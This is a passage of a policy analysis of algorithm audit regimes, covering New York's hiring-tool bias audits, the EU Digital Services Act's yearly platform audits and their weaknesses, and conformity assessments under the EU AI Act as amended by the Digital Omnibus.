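Employers can reasonably complain that the city requires them to publish figures that others can use against them, and that an employer that ignores the law may face less risk than one that obeys it. A legal minimum for the ratio would reduce the advantage of ignoring the law, because an employer could no longer keep a poor tool by not publishing its figures. Lawmakers could also limit the use of a published audit in court if the employer fixes the problem promptly, but that would take useful evidence away from applicants who had already suffered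 discrimination.

Larger fines alone would achieve little while employers see almost no chance of being fined. Complaints are a poor way to raise that chance because applicants seldom know enough about how an employer used a tool. The Comptroller concluded that DCWP could investigate on its own initiative, and DCWP's review of the 32 companies, which did not start from complaints, supports that conclusion. Wright and colleagues believed that the law gave DCWP no such power.

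Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination. At least one company stopped using these tools for jobs in the city, but its human recruiters could be more or less biased than the software. Researchers can't rely on the published ratios to find out, because employers choose which data to use and whether to publish.

Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the regulator before they use a tool, and want the regulator to keep all audits, old and new, on one public website. Applicants would no longer have to search for audits, but employers could still decide that they were exempt. Wright and colleagues would therefore apply the law to any system that produces a score or ranking from applicants' data, no matter how much weight the employer gives the result. A smaller change would be to require employers that claim an exemption to file a short statement of what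 software they use and how they use it.

Neither a register nor a broader definition would catch an auditor who used invented data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, running each system with its developers and auditors. Gujarat's pollution experiment repeated a random 20% of measurements for the same reason. New York could start with a much smaller share, because researchers found only 116 audits in the law's first 16 months.

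## The EU Digital Services Act: yearly audits of large platforms

The European Union requires much more of auditors than New York does, where they calculate a few ratios and need not say whether the results are acceptable. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which sets rules on illegal content, advertising and other online risks, makes the largest platforms hire an auditor every year. The auditor can examine the company's internal workings and must say whether it complies with each duty. But the platforms choose and pay the auditor. In the first two rounds, most auditors said little about how the platforms' algorithms work, and they often declined to judge compliance with duties that the European Commission was investigating.

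### What Article 37 requires

The audits apply to very large platforms, which are online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designates and supervises these services. Article 37 of the Act, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires each provider to undergo an independent audit at least once a year, at its own expense. The auditor checks whether the provider meets the Act's main duties, such as dealing with reports of illegal content, telling users why the platform removed a post, and keeping a public archive of advertisements. The audit also covers any voluntary codes of conduct the provider has signed under the Act.

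An auditor may not have sold the provider other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any in the 12 months after it. It may not audit the same provider under the Act for more than ten years in a row, and its fee may not depend on the result. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), a set of binding rules made under Article 37, the forbidden services include advice on internal controls and even a single test of the provider's content moderation, but a firm that audits the provider's accounts can still qualify.

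None of this removes the incentive for auditors to be lenient that the Gujarat experiment exposed, and the ten-year limit is much longer than Gujarat's limit of three.

The rules on access are much stronger than New York's. Before the audit starts, the provider must describe its internal controls, explain its relevant algorithms and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can then demand data (including personal data), documents, access to computer systems and test environments, and interviews with staff. The provider must also help the auditor get material that its contractors hold. It may not influence the auditor's methods or samples.

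The auditor must reach reasonable assurance, which the regulation defines as "high but not absolute". For each duty, the conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. "Positive with comments" means that the provider complies but that the auditor recommends improvements or has remarks on the provider's benchmarks. An auditor who cannot reach a conclusion must explain why. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on compliance with the Act negative, so a platform that fails one duty out of 80 gets the same overall opinion as one that fails 40. The separate conclusions are therefore more informative than the overall opinion.

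A provider that receives a less than positive audit opinion has one month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to write an implementation report. It can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons and describes any other steps it has taken to comply. The auditor cannot punish it for refusing, but the Commission can fine it up to 6% of global revenue for breaking the Act, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026).

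### Auditing a company's own risk assessment

Article 34 requires each provider to audit itself, in a sense. Every year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact, the provider must assess the "systemic risks" its service creates, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children, public health, elections and fundamental rights. The assessment has to consider the service's recommender systems (the programs that choose what each user sees), its content moderation and its advertising. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, for example by fake accounts, and differences between regions and languages, according to the text of the Article in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. The provider must keep the supporting documents for at least three years. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it has found.

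Suppose a video platform decides that its recommendations might lead teenagers to videos promoting extreme diets, rates the risk as low, and adds a warning label. An auditor could confirm that the platform held the right meetings, wrote down a reason for the rating, and added the label. Or the auditor could open accounts posing as 14-year-olds, count the diet videos they receive with and without the label, and judge whether the low rating was reasonable.

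The delegated regulation seems to call for something close to the more demanding version. Auditors must analyse whether the provider identified its risks appropriately and tested its assumptions with the people most affected, and whether its remedies are "reasonable, proportionate and effective". They must also compare how the provider dealt with each risk before and after a remedy. But they have to test an algorithm only if they have reasonable doubts about compliance or think a test is necessary, so an auditor who is satisfied with the paperwork can skip testing.

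### The first round of audits

The first 19 services published their audits in late 2024. The large accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of them, according to Albert in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* EY audited five of the eight social media platforms: Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat.

In KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), 16 of the 19 overall opinions (84%) were negative. This reflects the rule that one failure is enough to make the overall opinion negative. Of the conclusions on individual duties, 72% were positive, 17% positive with comments and 11% negative. On assessing and reducing risks, Albert found mostly favourable conclusions, disclaimers of opinion for four services, and negative conclusions only for X.

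Daniel Holznagel read most of the reports. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, he objects to how auditors set their criteria, how little they tested, and what they left out.

### Criteria supplied by the law or the platform

EY generally copied the text of the law as its audit criterion for each of Facebook's duties, sometimes adding Meta's own definition of a vague word. For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post obviously illegal content. Facebook took this to mean at least seven infringements in a year, after which it would block the user for 24 hours in the region concerned. Holznagel considers this surprisingly lenient, but he found no place in the Facebook audit where EY gave its own interpretation of the law or called Meta's inadequate. EY's contract with Meta had ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation".

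An auditor who does not decide what a duty means can miss a breach. Very large platforms must offer a feed that does not rely on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook and Instagram did not keep this setting, so users had to keep selecting it. EY's audit did not mention the problem. If EY had first decided what counts as a genuine choice, it would have had to say whether a setting that keeps reverting qualifies.

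Auditors can reply that nobody had told them what the law required, because the duties on risk were new and had no settled benchmarks, and that inventing benchmarks would be a subjective judgement. Holznagel accepts that auditors would disagree, as lower courts do, but thinks the disagreement would help clarify the law. Holznagel also argues that Article 37 requires auditors to assess whether a platform complies with the Act, not with the platform's reading of it.

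That reading of Article 37 is persuasive, but the Commission's own regulation undercuts it, so the Commission shares the blame for weak criteria. The regulation requires auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the provider's benchmarks. Its preamble adds that if a provider meets its own benchmarks and the auditor has remarks on them, the conclusion should be "positive with comments". An auditor who thought seven infringements far too many could apparently say so and still pass Facebook.

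The platforms' definitions are at least public now. Before the audits, outsiders did not know that Facebook defined "timely" handling of a user's complaint as 72 hours. A regulator or a campaign group can argue that this is too slow.

### Little testing, and no opinion on algorithms

To check whether Facebook acknowledges reports of illegal content, EY "inspected a submission" and confirmed that Facebook sent an automatic receipt. Holznagel would have liked auditors to submit many reports from different accounts, in different ways, and measure what happened. EY may have done more than it described, but its account is too brief to tell.

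*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok covered control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive data. Platforms may not show profile-based advertisements to users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. In the YouTube audit, EY wrote that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" that the service separated minors from adults, but gave no accuracy figure. For Facebook and Instagram, the auditors accepted the user's stated age as reasonable certainty, so a 13-year-old who claims to be 20 counts as an adult.

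KPMG was more candid about the limits of its TikTok audit. It said it could not determine whether users' choices had properly changed their recommendations throughout the audited period, because it lacked evidence on all the changes TikTok had made to its systems. TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted such limits, while YouTube passed although no statistics were published. Comparing the two platforms' results could therefore penalise TikTok for having the more open auditor.

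The auditors worked under ISAE 3000, an international standard for checking matters other than past financial accounts. Its usual techniques include inspecting documents, watching staff, asking questions and repeating a procedure. Solarova and colleagues argue that these techniques suit systems that stay the same until somebody changes them, such as an approval process for invoices. A recommender system keeps learning from new data, so a check in March may reveal little about how the system behaves in June.

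Solarova and colleagues propose testing platforms with simulated users. They cite a study in which accounts that had never left a comment saw the explanation "You commented on similar videos" on 34% of the TikTok videos they were shown. An auditor who confirmed only that TikTok offered explanations would have missed that these were false. Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of four reports, and the confidential versions may describe better tests.

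In the "inherent limitations" section of its YouTube report, EY wrote that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems" because algorithms may not work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contain similar statements, and Holznagel calls these disclaimers a white flag.

EY did inspect code and documents for YouTube's recommender system, and confirmed that the main factors matched YouTube's public description. This helps show whether the description is true, but not whether the recommendations harm anyone. The risk of an algorithm going wrong is a strange reason not to examine it, especially since the law requires auditors to have technical expertise.

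### No conclusion while the Commission investigates

EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, including those on assessing risks, reducing them and protecting minors. KPMG did the same for six of TikTok's. In each case the Commission was already investigating. EY said that the investigation might produce significant evidence against the company, so it could not be sure it had enough information to judge.

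The European Contact Group, whose members include the accounting firms EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO, had advised auditors that in many cases they should not reach a conclusion on a duty under investigation. Albert suspects the unstated reason was liability. An auditor who passes a platform shortly before the Commission fines it could face legal claims or professional discipline.

Article 37 allows for an auditor who is "unable to audit certain specific elements", so it does not forbid disclaimers outright. But EY reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work. Since reasonable assurance does not require certainty, EY could have examined the evidence it had, reached a conclusion, and warned readers that the Commission might know more.

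An investigation should arguably lead auditors to do more work. The delegated regulation requires tests if an auditor has reasonable doubts, and it lists outside indications of risk as one source of such doubts. Holznagel thinks the opening of an investigation counts as one of these indications. Under the auditors' approach, an investigation has the opposite effect, and auditors tell the public nothing about the duties that worry the Commission most.

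The silence can last for years. The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and had not decided the part on systemic risks by early November 2026. An appeal against a decision could keep the matter open for years more. When Albert wrote in late 2025, the Commission had not formally said whether it accepted these disclaimers.

### X replaces its auditor

Contrary to the industry's advice, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, judged X's handling of systemic risks even though the Commission was investigating it. FTI gave negative conclusions on X's duties to consider how the service's design affects those risks and to reduce them.

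FTI found gaps in how X had assessed the influence of its recommender systems, content moderation, advertising and use of data. X claimed to have a separate assessment of the risks from data but did not produce it. FTI also criticised X's treatment of its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, under which X leaves some borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. X had listed the policy only as a way to reduce harm, but FTI expected X to also consider that leaving those posts up could increase harm.

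FTI also gave no conclusion on whether X had kept its supporting documents. In this case, FTI had looked for evidence but could not verify that X had kept the documents or even created them.

Holznagel credits FTI for testing the readability of X's terms of service and for publishing its benchmark. X may have been less compliant than other platforms, so its bad results do not prove that the other auditors were lenient. But FTI showed that an auditor can do this work during an investigation.

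X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk. It cited the investigation, uncertainty about what the law required, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. Article 37 lets a provider refuse if it gives reasons, and the last reason had some merit, since the Commission's interpretation carries more weight than an auditor's. Still, FTI had pointed out missing analysis that X could have supplied without waiting. Any platform under investigation could also use the same argument to postpone improvements for years.

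For the second round X hired BDO, which followed the industry's advice and gave no conclusion on duties under investigation. Albert takes this as a sign that a platform can replace an inconvenient auditor with a more deferential one. X's motive is not on record, and some other EU audit rules require companies to change auditors. Of the other 18 original services, only AliExpress also changed auditors. Whatever X intended, the public got less information about X's risks in 2025 than in 2024.

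Article 37 limits how long a provider may keep the same auditor but does not stop the provider from replacing that auditor after one year. The Commission could partly address this by requiring a provider that changes auditors to ask the new one to follow up on each earlier negative conclusion.

### An improvement that may not be one

The second round, in November 2025, looked better. KPMG analysed 23 reports, some of which KPMG firms had written, and found that 79% of conclusions were positive, up from 72%, and 6% were negative, down from 11%. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive one with comments. Nineteen services still received a negative overall opinion. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because of the Commission's investigations.

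In both years, KPMG's shares for positive, positive with comments and negative add up to 100%, so they exclude duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. For example, an auditor might judge 80 duties and find 60 positive, 10 positive with comments and 10 negative. If the auditor declines the next year to judge the 10 duties it had found negative, because the Commission is investigating them, the positive share rises from 75% to 86% and the negative share falls from 12.5% to zero, even though the platform has changed nothing.

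Something similar happened at X in the second round. Under the delegated regulation, an overall opinion is negative only if at least one conclusion is negative, and X had no negative conclusions on individual duties. According to KPMG, BDO still gave X a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations, while the same circumstances led Facebook's and Instagram's auditor to give no overall opinion. Both outcomes are hard to compare with those of the other audits.

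The results for the duties on risk were as follows.

| Duty | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and assess risks | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how the service's design and use affect them | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

Platforms did best on keeping documents, which is easy to check. Auditors were also willing to give negative conclusions on other precise duties, such as promptly telling a person who reported illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the conclusions on that duty were negative, up from 15%. Auditors seem more willing to fail a platform when they can point to a late or missing message than when they would have to argue that it underestimated a danger to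 public debate.

Auditors no longer reached any negative conclusions about recommender systems. KPMG attributes this to better disclosure but notes that many platforms still explain too little about how much weight each factor has. These conclusions cover what platforms tell users and which options they offer, not whether the recommendations are safe.

### Audit opinions and the Commission's findings

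One way to judge an audit is to compare it with a regulator's later findings. By early November 2026, the European Commission had imposed three fines under the Act, according to its *List of designated VLOPs and VLOSEs*. The comparison is fair only if the auditor and the Commission judged the same duty over roughly the same period.

| Service | Duty | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's finding |
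|---|---|---|---|
| X | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | 2024: negative on two duties (FTI). 2025: none, because of the investigation (BDO) | No decision by 6 November 2026 |
| X | Transparency, including the advertising archive | 2025: none on duties under investigation (BDO) | Breach; €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| AliExpress | Assessing and reducing systemic risks | 2024: disclaimer (KPMG) | Breach; €550 million fine, July 2026 |
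| Temu | Assessing systemic risks | No audit published by December 2025 | Breach; €200 million fine, May 2026 |

The Commission fined X for transparency failures, including an advertising archive that lacked essential data and was hard to use. FTI's negative conclusions on risk concerned other duties, so the fine does not prove them right. The Commission has neither confirmed nor rejected those conclusions, and in January 2026 it widened its investigation to include X's chatbot Grok.

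AliExpress is the closest match. The Commission opened its case in March 2024, during the first audit period. Its preliminary findings of June 2025 concerned Articles 34 and 35 (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act*), on which KPMG had issued a disclaimer. In July 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million for failing both to assess and to reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit goods (European Commission, *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The case ran for 28 months, so the fine may also reflect conduct after KPMG's audit. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate (Jahangir, *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*, 2026).

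Cyprus Mail's *EU fines AliExpress €550 million over DSA breaches* (2026) reports that one of AliExpress's faults was failing to assess realistically whether it had enough staff to review suspicious products. Auditors have the right to interview staff and see their workloads, so it seems they could easily detect this fault.

Temu has no published audit opinion to compare. The Commission designated it in May 2024, so under the delegated regulation's timetable its auditor should have finished by about the end of September 2025. KPMG found no published report by December. The auditor may have identified Temu's faults in an unpublished report.

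According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu based its 2024 assessment on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site. A careful auditor could have noticed that by reading the assessment. Temu also seriously underestimated how often customers would encounter illegal goods. The Commission established this partly by having an independent organisation buy and test products. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or parts that could choke a child.

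An auditor too could order a few hundred products and send them to a laboratory, at Temu's expense. Temu objected that the fine concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems, according to Politis' *EU Fines Temu €200 Million Over Dangerous Products and Failed Safety Checks*. A prompt audit could have revealed the problem much earlier, while Temu still had time to correct it and avoid a fine.

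None of the three fines shows an auditor passing a platform on a duty that the Commission then found it had breached. Stripchat may become the first such case. Its auditor passed it on every duty in the second round, but in March 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings against it. Under the regulation's timetable, the auditor should have finished by about April 2025, a month before the Commission opened its case, so there was no open investigation to stop the auditor from reaching a conclusion. The Commission has not made a final decision, and its findings may concern a later period. But if it confirms a breach during the audited period, the auditor will have missed it.

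There are too few decisions to calculate how often the auditors are right. The Commission has also investigated only some of the platforms, so a lenient audit of one of the others could go unnoticed.

### The reports of November 2026

Scott and Jahangir (2026) described the first third-round documents in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* on 1 December 2026, when not every service had published its own. They found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. This partly resolves the auditors' complaint about missing benchmarks, because they can now assess child protection against a standard that the platform did not write.

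Pornhub again refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI, which also audits Pornhub, rejected the argument and found the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, even though the Commission had an open case against Pornhub. FTI's work for Pornhub also shows that losing X as a client did not drive a stricter auditor out of the market. But Pornhub still has not changed its policy, so an auditor's criticism may achieve little until the Commission acts on it.

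A year earlier, companies had mostly described generative AI as an emerging threat. It now appears throughout their assessments. X acknowledged that AI features make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but it treated this mostly as a risk from images made elsewhere. The Commission was meanwhile investigating whether Grok had generated such images on X. The auditor will not say whether X's omission is acceptable if it declines to judge any duty under investigation.

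### ChatGPT's first audit

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. It also designated Reddit and Roblox that day, bringing the total to 28 services, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. OpenAI has until the end of December 2026 to comply with the additional duties.

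The first audit will cover the period that begins then, four months after the designation. The auditor must complete its report within a year of that date, by about the end of December 2027, but the report may not be published until later. The original 19 services became subject to audit in late August 2023 and published their first reports about 15 months later. If OpenAI takes the same time, its first report will be published around the end of March 2028.

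The delegated regulation already mentions chat features based on large language models. For these, the auditor should first examine the company's own controls, then choose tests based on how strong those controls are. The preamble suggests testing the system in a simulated environment and trying to make it fail. The auditor's samples must represent the whole audited period and take account of relevant changes to the service.

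## The EU AI Act: checks before a high-risk system is sold

Under the Digital Services Act, auditors examine platforms that are already running. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires the company that develops a "high-risk" AI system, called the provider, to show that the system meets the law's requirements before selling it. For most high-risk systems, including hiring software, the provider does this "conformity assessment" alone. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so no provider has yet had to meet them.

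### Non-discrimination, from guideline to standard

Smuha's *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* contrasts the EU's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI regulation elsewhere. The EU started with guidelines too. In April 2019, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which set out seven requirements, including "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness".

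The guidelines told developers to avoid unfair bias and, where possible, to remove discriminatory bias while collecting data. They also called for systems that disabled people can use, and for consulting the people a system affects. They covered every kind of AI, but they were voluntary and gave no way to tell whether a developer had followed them.

In July 2020 the same group published a self-assessment list for developers. Its questions include whether they considered how diverse and representative their data were, whether they tested the system on specific groups, and whether they consulted affected communities about the definition of fairness. A team that had never thought about older job applicants might do so after reading the list. But developers need not show anyone their answers, and they face no consequence for answering "no" to every question.

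Article 10 of the Act made part of this binding, but only on providers of high-risk systems. They must examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take "appropriate" measures against them. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Providers must document all this, an authority can check it, and a breach can lead to a fine. Article 10 leaves out the question about consulting affected communities.

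Article 10 also gives no test for whether the training data represents a group well enough. For example, a provider might train a hiring program on 9,600 past applications from people under 55 and 400 from people over 55, although older people make up 12% of current applicants. One assessor could decide that 4% is too low a share, while another could decide that 400 people are enough to learn from.

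CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are drafting a technical standard on bias, prEN 18283, which is meant to fill this gap. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, it covers bias from design choices as well as from data, which is broader than Article 10. But the description includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification" (a deployer is an organisation that uses the system). If the final standard let companies decide which bias is unwanted, a provider that never specified equal treatment of older applicants might have little to test.

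The draft's measures of bias were also unfinished when Davenport, who leads the working group on data, presented its outline in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act* and marked that part "help welcomed". A useful standard would state the smallest gap between groups that a test must be able to detect. With selection rates near 50%, a test on 400 older applicants would usually reveal a ten-point gap but could easily miss a five-point one.

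Leaving the details to a standard also means that a technical committee decides them instead of elected legislators. According to a European Ombudsman case, a complainant had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for the two standards bodies and the mix of experts on the committee. The mix matters because some of the committee's choices, such as how large a gap between groups is acceptable, are partly political.

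### Who checks which system

The Act treats a system as high-risk if its intended use is on a list that includes biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, policing and migration, or if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, whose safety law requires an outside check. Article 43 determines who carries out the conformity assessment.

If the provider of a biometric system has applied harmonised standards, it can either assess the system itself or hire a notified body, as the European Commission's *Article 43* explains. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* reproduces these conditions. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal, and the law presumes that a provider who follows one meets the requirements it covers.

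| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring or credit scoring | The provider |
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards fully applied | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice |
| Biometrics, without them | A notified body |
| AI in medical devices, toys, lifts and similar products | Whoever the product's own safety law requires |

For biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public market surveillance authority replaces the notified body, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 43*.

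Providers of biometric systems must get an outside check while standards are missing, but the check becomes optional once standards exist. Good standards make self-assessment more reliable by giving providers clearer audit criteria, but they don't reduce a provider's interest in passing.

### What a notified body examines

The notified body first examines the provider's quality management system, the procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. It then reads the technical documentation, which must include test reports and the measures the provider used to look for discriminatory effects. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data. The notified body can demand more evidence, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's tests are not good enough.

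A notified body starts with the data and paperwork, unlike an auditor with black-box access. It can see the trained model and its parameters only after trying all other reasonable ways to verify compliance and finding them insufficient, so it may never see the weights.

A system that fails gets no certificate and cannot go on sale. If it fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. A certificate for a biometric system lasts up to four years. The notified body carries out periodic audits during that time and must approve changes that could affect compliance.

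The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, as Gujarat's factories chose and paid their auditors. The Act requires the body to be independent of the provider, its competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. The body's managers and assessors may not take part in developing or marketing high-risk systems, or do consultancy that could compromise their judgement. A national authority designates and monitors each body. A provider must also declare that it has not sent the same application to another notified body, and notified bodies must tell each other about refusals. These rules make it harder for a provider to switch to another body after failing. A provider can still start with the body it expects to be the most lenient, and nobody routinely repeats a sample of the assessments.

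Certifiers that rely on paperwork can miss dangerous products. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland was certifying its quality system. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants, although they had to act on signs of a problem. Under the AI Act, a notified body could similarly approve a system on the basis of the provider's own tests.

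In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took the choice of assessor away from some providers. The Commission's AI Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI that is part of a very large platform. When such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission is responsible for it and appoints a notified body to act on its behalf. The provider still pays that body directly but, unlike under Article 43, cannot choose it. This will affect few systems, because only biometric ones are likely to need an outside assessment.

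### A hiring tool

Suppose a company with 80 employees sells a program that scores job applicants from their CVs. The program is high-risk because the Act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to filter applications or evaluate candidates. Unlike New York's law, the Act applies regardless of how much weight an employer gives the score. The Act exempts systems for narrow tasks that pose no significant risk, such as converting CVs to a common format, but it doesn't exempt systems that profile people, and scoring applicants on their experience and abilities is profiling.

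The company must manage the program's risks, meet the data requirements, keep logs, write instructions for employers, and make human oversight possible. It then checks its own quality system and documentation, with no outside review required, before signing a declaration of conformity, adding the CE mark and registering the program in an EU database.

Suppose the company's tests show that the program selects 30% of men and 24% of women, an impact ratio of 0.80. Article 10 sets no minimum ratio, so the company must decide whether the gap is likely to lead to illegal discrimination. That may depend on whether the program measures something the job requires. Its staff might correct the gap or write a paragraph explaining why it is acceptable. An authority could disagree with their decision only if it later reviewed the file.

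Applicants would not see the 0.80 ratio, which would stay in the provider's files. The EU's public database contains the declaration and a description of the program, but it does not require selection rates. New York makes employers publish their ratios but, unlike the EU, sets no standard for them.

Testing for racial bias requires data on ethnicity, which European employers seldom hold. The Omnibus moved the rules on using such data into a new Article 4a and extended them to employers and to systems that are not high-risk. Providers may use sensitive data when nothing else would reveal a bias, provided they secure the data, do not let other parties receive or access them, and delete them afterwards. Read literally, the ban on sharing could prevent a provider from showing the data to an auditor it had hired voluntarily. A notified body has its own right to see the data, but hiring tools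 do not need a notified body's assessment.

### A remote biometric identification system

Suppose a company sells cameras that compare the faces of people in a railway station with a list of people banned from it. This is remote biometric identification, because the cameras identify people at a distance without their involvement. Unlocking a phone with one's face does not count, because the phone only confirms that the user is its owner. The Act largely prohibits police from using remote biometric identification live in public places, except for a few purposes such as finding a missing person. Data protection law may rule out many private uses.

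If the company has applied harmonised standards for all the requirements, it can assess the system itself. Because the standards are unfinished, it would have to go to a notified body.

Suppose 100,000 people pass the cameras each day, and the company reports that the system wrongly matches 0.1% of them, or 100 people. The rate is 0.3% for a group that makes up a fifth of the passengers and 0.05% for everyone else, which means 60 false matches among 20,000 people and 40 among the other 80,000. The overall rate is correct, but it doesn't show that one group is six times as likely to be stopped by mistake. A notified body with access to the test data could calculate the separate rates or require the company to do so. It could also ask whether the test photographs resemble those taken in a badly lit station.

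Anyone using the system must have two competent people confirm a match before acting on it, except in policing and migration where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. Both people may still make the same mistake if they check the same blurred image.

If the customer were a police force, a market surveillance authority would act as the notified body. The company could not choose a lenient assessor, but the same authority would later have to investigate a system it had approved.

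### Checks by users and authorities

Some deployers must write a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using a high-risk system. These deployers include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. In the assessment, they describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do, who will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. They then report the results to the market surveillance authority but do not need its approval.

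A public hospital that uses the hiring program must write this assessment, but an ordinary supermarket need not. The Omnibus lets deployers reuse parts of any data protection assessment they have already written. This saves work, but a deployer who mostly copies from it could overlook harms unrelated to privacy, such as unfair rejection of applicants.

After a system goes on sale, market surveillance authorities can obtain its documentation and data, and its source code if other methods have failed. They can order the provider to correct or withdraw it. Providers must monitor their systems in use and report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Anyone can complain. Equality bodies can also see the documentation, though under the Omnibus they must now request it through the market surveillance authority.

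Member states organise this work differently. Cyprus gave the whole job to its Commissioner of Communications, while Finland divided it among several existing bodies, according to a June 2026 overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu. Bodies like Finland's may know their industries better. But a vendor that sells hiring systems in many countries could face authorities with very different amounts of time and expertise.

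A company that breaks the rules on high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The limits are €35 million or 7% for using a prohibited system, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities false information. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. The Omnibus extended this relief to somewhat larger companies, called small mid-caps. Notified bodies can also be fined. The Act's list of fines doesn't cover failing to write an impact assessment, so national law usually sets that penalty.

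### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have applied. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities and assessment systems.

| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the list, such as hiring and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
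| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |

A provider that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. A vendor could release a hiring program in November 2027 and avoid the assessment for years. Frequent software updates should limit this, although providers will have a reason to call each update minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly.

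The Omnibus also reduced the number of products the rules cover. It moved machinery to a separate regime, under which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery law by August 2028. And it clarified that AI used only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger someone.

The marked-up law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the core of Article 10 stayed the same. Article 43 kept its division of labour, but assessments of AI in regulated products must now also cover the provider's quality management system. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems. Critics who want stricter checks can make a similar complaint, since the delay did not add a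 requirement for outside assessment of hiring tools.

### How ready the system is in late 2026

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, for delivery by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted exceptional measures, including a small group to finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

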